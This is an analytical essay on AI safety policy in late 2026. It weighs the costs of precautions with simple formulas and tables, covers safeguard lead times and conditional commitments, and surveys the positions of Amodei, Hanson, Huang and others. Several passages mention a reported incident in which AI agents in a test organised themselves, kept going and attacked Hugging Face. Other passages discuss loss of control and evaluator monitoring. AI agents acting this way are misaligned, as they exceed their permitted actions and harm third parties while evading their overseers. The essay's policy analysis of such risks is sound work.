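By late 2026, developers were struggling to show that their strongest models were too weak to do serious harm, and forecasts of what would come next still differed by decades. Governments and companies have to choose precautions without settling the forecast, just as a family can insure its house without predicting a fire. To choose well, they need a rough idea of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what benefits and drawbacks a precaution would have.

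### When does a precaution pay?

Let *p* be the chance that AI reaches a level at which it causes a particular loss, *D* the size of that loss, *r* the share of it that a precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. On average, the precaution pays when

*p* × *r* × *D* > *C*.

The smallest chance of harm that justifies it is therefore *C* ÷ (*r* × *D*).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests a rough value for *D* in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worries that in 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behave as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The table uses $300 billion for such an attack and $10 trillion for something much worse. The costs and the shares prevented are made up.

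| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Chance needed, $300 billion loss | Chance needed, $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and testing | $0.3 billion | 5% | 2% | 0.06% |
| Stronger security | $6 billion | 30% | 7% | 0.2% |
| One-year halt to development | $400 billion | 60% | Never worth it | 7% |

On these numbers, someone who gives the $10 trillion loss a 1% chance should support monitoring and security but oppose a halt. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore disagree about policy because they have different precautions in mind.

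Precautions also overlap. If stronger security already prevents 30% of the loss and adding a halt would raise that to 60%, the halt adds only 30 percentage points, and the chance needed to justify it doubles to 13%.

The formula works best for losses that people can recover from. Most families pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because losing the house would ruin them. By the same reasoning, a society should be willing to spend more than the formula suggests to avoid a loss it could never reverse.

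### How long can a safeguard wait?

If a dangerous level is *n* doublings away, each doubling takes *T* months and a safeguard takes *L* months to build, the time left before work has to start is

*n* × *T* − *L*.

Suppose the dangerous level is five doublings away and the safeguard takes 24 months. The two doubling times below are close to those people usually quote for recent progress and for the longer trend.

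| Doubling time | Dangerous level arrives | Time left before work has to start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months from now | None: already 4 months late |
| 7 months | 35 months from now | 11 months |

Now suppose each pace is equally likely. The average arrival time is 27.5 months, so a planner who used the average would think there were 3.5 months to spare. But a safeguard started after that delay would leave people unprotected for 7.5 months if the faster pace proved right. Starting today would cut that to four months, and waiting the full 11 months would raise it to 15.

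The distance to the dangerous level is also uncertain. If the true level is a quarter of what people assume, it is two doublings closer, so the safeguard has to start 8 to 14 months sooner.

Legislation is an especially slow safeguard. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act. A law that takes three years would arrive 16 months late at the faster pace in this example and one month late even at the slower one.

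### When is it better to wait for evidence?

Waiting can save the whole cost of a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes dangerous, in which case the loss would be 100 units, and a safeguard begun now would prevent half of it. Suppose also that people will know in a year whether the danger is real. They can build the safeguard now or wait and build it only if they need it, but starting late may make it less effective.

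| Choice | Average net gain, safeguard costs 8 | Average net gain, safeguard costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Wait, still prevents 50% | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Wait, prevents only 25% | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Wait, prevents only 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 |

For the expensive safeguard, waiting is better even if the delay makes it half as effective. For the cheap one, waiting is better only if the delay does almost no harm. In general, waiting wins when

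(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × (*r* − *r*′) × *D*,

where *r*′ is the share of the loss that a late safeguard would prevent. The left side is the average saving from not building something unnecessary, and the right side is the average extra loss from building it late.

All this depends on the evidence arriving in time. Because a slowdown is hard to predict, people might watch the trend for a year and still be as unsure as before, with a year less to prepare. Waiting makes most sense when people can say what result they are waiting for and when it will come.

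People can also do the cheap part of a safeguard first. Suppose the safeguard that costs 8 needs a year of planning, which costs 1, and then a year of building, which costs 7. If they spend the first year planning and build only if the evidence then calls for it, the average net gain is 7.6, almost as much as from waiting without any penalty.

Amodei describes Anthropic's earlier policy in much the same way. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so binding rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, partly to provide better evidence for later decisions. He thinks the reason for waiting has since disappeared, citing Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. But he fears that the first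 government actions are at least a year behind the technology, which suggests that waiting also had a drawback.

### Does preparing for a plateau cost nothing?

In their September 2026 paper, Gusev and Bernal Neira claim that a university, journal or other research institution that prepares for progress and then meets a plateau "has lost nothing", whereas one that bets on a plateau and is wrong has to make larger changes in less time. Their reason is that agents already produce results faster than people can review them, so institutions need new ways to check work, give credit and train researchers even if AI never improves again.

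The claim is nearly right for those changes, because their benefits don't depend on the trend, though they still take staff time. It doesn't hold for every kind of preparation. If a university stopped training young researchers because it expected agents to replace them, and progress then stalled, it would have lost years of new scientists. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend the much safer step of deciding in advance how to respond if, for example, AI review becomes as reliable as expert review.

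Some precautions against catastrophe are enormously more burdensome than others. Monitoring is less burdensome than the rest, but developers still find it inconvenient. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have given outside evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Six weeks is about a third of the doubling time if abilities double every four months, and almost half of Anthropic's lead if a rival is three months behind. The delay therefore sets the company back much more than it slows the field, because other developers keep going.

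A long halt in AI development could lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose a one-year halt delayed a cure for a disease that kills 500,000 people a year. If the halt also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by one percentage point, it would save a million lives on average, which is more than the 500,000 lost to the delay. If it reduced the chance by only 0.3 points, it would save 300,000, too few to make up for those deaths. Nobody can estimate such a small change in risk with any confidence, so this calculation can't settle whether a halt is justified.

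A halt to new models wouldn't stop people from benefiting from existing ones. At the Dreamforce conference in September, Amodei said that if development froze immediately, people would be getting only about 5–10% of the value already available (TechRadar, *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'*, 2026). How much people would lose from a halt therefore depends on how many of the hoped-for benefits need stronger models.

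### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that AI will probably develop like energy or transport, with many competing suppliers offering similar systems, abilities growing gradually, and people dealing with most problems as they appear. He says engineers usually need to know in detail how a system does its job before they can control it, so work on control done long before then is likely to be wasted. Money invested now instead of spent on that work would also pay for much more analysis later.

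Hanson compares losing control of an AI system to a coup in which managers stop obeying a company's owners. Companies have ways to prevent that, and if one company fails to, its competitors are in little danger. Where an accident could hurt bystanders, he would make the owner liable and require insurance. He thinks early work on control makes sense mainly if one AI system might suddenly leap far ahead of all the others, which would be very unusual in the history of technology. He is puzzled that many experts reject that scenario but still want early work.

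Gradual progress can still be fast. An ability that doubles smoothly every four months grows 64-fold in two years. If a safeguard takes two years to build, people have to start long before the danger arrives.

His point about investment also depends on timing. At 5% interest, money grows more than fourfold in 30 years but by only about 8% in 20 months. Saving the money could be wise if dangerous systems are decades away, but if they are two years away, the interest is worth much less than the lost time.

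Hanson has a stronger argument when he says that control work needs concrete detail. Amodei agrees that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently enough to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But researchers now have the detail Hanson wanted. The Hugging Face attack alone left thousands of records of how agents organised themselves and why they kept going. The attack also partly supports Hanson, because it was small enough that people could recover and learn from it.

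Liability gives companies a strong reason to prevent losses they can pay for, but it does less to prevent larger ones. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause a $10 trillion loss. It can't lose more than it has, so it would bear only a tenth of the damage. A precaution that is worthwhile for society at a 1% chance of disaster would then be worthwhile for the company only at 10%. Insurance would help if insurers could cover the full loss, but their money is limited too, and compensation is impossible if a disaster kills everyone.

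### Tiny chances of vast losses

If *D* can be as large as anyone likes, the formula can seem to justify any precaution. Someone could claim a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing something worth a trillion trillion dollars and ask for a billion dollars to prevent it. Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A decision rule that requires paying in every such case is useless, because people can invent threats faster than anyone can pay to prevent them.

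One reason to reject these demands is that people can't measure tiny probabilities well enough to use them. An error of one percentage point hardly changes an estimate of 10%, but it can make an estimate of one in a million too low by a factor of 10,000. The precaution also has to work, and for a vague threat, *r* may be as tiny as *p*. The precaution could also be about as likely to make the outcome worse.

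The argument from the trend doesn't depend on a tiny probability. In September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). A safety lead at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Neither number comes from a record of similar events, and the two forecasts may not cover the same period. But in the first table, stronger security is worth buying at a 0.2% chance of a $10 trillion loss, so opposing it on those figures would require being more than 99.8% sure of safety. Little of the evidence about AI supports that much certainty in either direction.

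The objection is still a good reason to distrust extreme measures defended only by the size of the possible loss. Anyone who proposes one should be able to explain how the harm would happen and why the measure would prevent it.

### Harms that are already happening

Some critics object that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms, such as prisoners who lose a chance of parole because of a biased system. The probability of those harms is 1 because they are already happening. Lawmakers have limited time, and companies may prefer a debate about future systems to one about the products they sell today.

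Spending to prevent a possible catastrophe can save more or less than spending to reduce existing harm, depending on how much of the loss it prevents. Suppose $1 million would prevent a tenth of an existing harm costing $50 million, saving $5 million. If the same money prevented 1% of the loss from a $100 billion catastrophe that had a 1% chance of happening, it would save $10 million on average. If it prevented only 0.1%, it would save $1 million on average. The benefit of reducing existing harm is much easier to check, so it makes sense to spend some of the money there even when a rough calculation favours preventing the catastrophe.

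Outside audits and incident reports can reveal both ordinary failures and dangerous ones, and liability applies to both. But Amodei's June proposal would let the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Those grounds wouldn't cover a biased parole system, so the critics are right that a law designed for catastrophes could fail to help people whom AI already harms.

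A federal AI law could leave people with less protection if it stopped states from passing their own AI laws. Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a careless company from being sued. If legislators kept both conditions, new rules to prevent catastrophe would take away less of the protection people already have.

### AI as a normal technology

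In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did. After a better model is invented, companies still have to build products around it and people have to reorganise their work, which can take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to adjust, and they think institutions can keep control of AI even as models become more capable.

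"AI as Normal Technology" favors *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, over measures that keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such restrictions could concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic action against superintelligence could itself do serious damage.

The slow spread of AI in hospitals supports the forecast of slow adoption, but such delays do little to hold back criminals. AI developers also adopt their own products quickly, as Anthropic has done with Claude, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. In cases like these, the time between a new ability and possible harm may be weeks.

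Resilience is attractive partly because it doesn't require an accurate forecast of AI progress. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance each year of being shut down by an AI-assisted cyberattack and a 10% chance of being shut down by ordinary criminals or equipment failure. Reliable backups help in both cases, so the hospital can count a total risk of about 15% when deciding whether to buy them. Most of the benefit would remain even if AI stopped improving.

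But resilience only helps when recovery is possible. It could greatly reduce the damage from a cyberattack but do nothing about a permanent loss of human control. People who consider such a loss plausible have reason to want some safeguards meant to prevent it, and can still accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Commitments that depend on a test

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to do something if a test gives a certain result. A developer might promise that if a model can break into a defended network, it will limit access to that model until better safeguards are ready. As with the agreement Carlini proposed, a sceptic should lose nothing by accepting this, and someone more worried gets a response agreed before stopping would lose money. If a precaution costs 8 units and has a 20% chance of being needed, the average cost of promising it is 1.6 units.

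Tests have to show that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability while there is still time to add safeguards. Suppose a developer tests every four months, takes two months to analyse the results and needs six more to put safeguards in place. A model that reaches the trigger for safeguards just after a test could then go a year without them, so the trigger has to be set a year of progress below the dangerous level.

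| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Where the trigger has to be |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 30% of the dangerous level |
| 4 months | 8 times | 12.5% |
| 2 months | 64 times | 1.6% |

The weak point of conditional commitments is that progress may speed up after a developer sets the trigger. If the developer assumes a four-month doubling time and progress then becomes twice as fast, a model gets from the trigger to the dangerous level in six months instead of twelve, and the safeguards could be six months late. Given METR's findings at Anthropic, a developer can't rule this out.

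If a test is inconclusive, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was, a developer that promised to stop if the test showed danger could carry on, while one that promised to continue only if the test showed safety would have to stop. The second promise is stricter and offers more protection, but it could also hold back many harmless models if the tests are poor.

Anthropic has begun an experiment that resembles the stricter rule. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that would make later models more capable. That is enough time for quick tests but not for a thorough review, since METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 12%. Lotz reports that Amodei considers the experiment a small first step toward a speed limit.

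Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has suggested another way to monitor progress by publishing the *perplexity* of its base models (models before any further training) over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. This could be a steadier measure than benchmarks that models soon saturate, but it would miss most of what developers add afterwards with reinforcement learning and tools.

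### Where the main actors stood by December 2026

In his September essay, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, though not a halt. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them to study and improve today's models.

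Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Infobae objected that this would let outsiders watch Anthropic without slowing it down, and that any actual slowdown always depended on someone else. Competitors would need an exemption from American antitrust law even to discuss their pace. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, largely shared Amodei's diagnosis but said that the industry was gambling with people's lives.

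The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly answered that objection on 30 November. It disclosed the six-week delay and the 14-day wait, which Anthropic had chosen without waiting for its rivals. It also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes developers can build AI safely.

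Mowshowitz supported much of the proposal but thought it did too little. He argued that developers already test their models, so a legal duty to test achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believes AI can be built safely, and whether he would want a pause if every country joined it. The last question matters because a worldwide pause would address the fear of falling behind, but the other two reasons against pausing would still apply.

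Other developers agreed with Amodei in more general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to let in outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" without backing any particular policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Altman had called for American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Later that month he said OpenAI's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

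Huang opposed a general slowdown and, according to *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026), any new legislation. He said companies don't have to choose between speed and safety, because safety is an engineering problem they can solve while moving quickly. But he told them to pause if they felt that the company was out of control or the product wouldn't be safe, without giving a test for either condition. Huang and Amodei both accept that a developer should sometimes stop, but they disagree about who should decide and how much evidence is needed. Both also have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that developers use and Anthropic sells the models.

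President Donald Trump rejected government limits on AI. On 29 September he promised to "never stifle" AI and described its development as a contest with China that has no second place, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. The same day, he and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal and external reviews. Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quoted him saying the companies "understand that they have to self-police".

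Competition with China is a serious objection to slowing down alone. If a rival keeps going, a pause prevents less of the danger and has greater drawbacks. How much this weakens the case for a pause depends on the size of the lead. Trump also said the United States was "leading by a lot", and if that is true, it can delay briefly and stay ahead. With a nine-month lead, for example, a six-week delay would still leave more than seven months.

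Keeping that lead depends partly on who gets the best chips, which is why Amodei wants to keep export controls while negotiating with China. According to a Democrat who questioned him, Huang acknowledged to members of Congress in December that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of those controls (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Enforcing the controls better would make a slowdown less risky for the United States without requiring any developer to stop.

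When Amodei wrote his second essay, Congress had passed no major AI safety law and was due to come under Democratic control in January. In September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) judged that significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Waiting for such an incident is also a conditional policy, but the harm itself triggers it. If a law then takes three years, it can help only against later incidents, and only if the first one leaves people able to respond.
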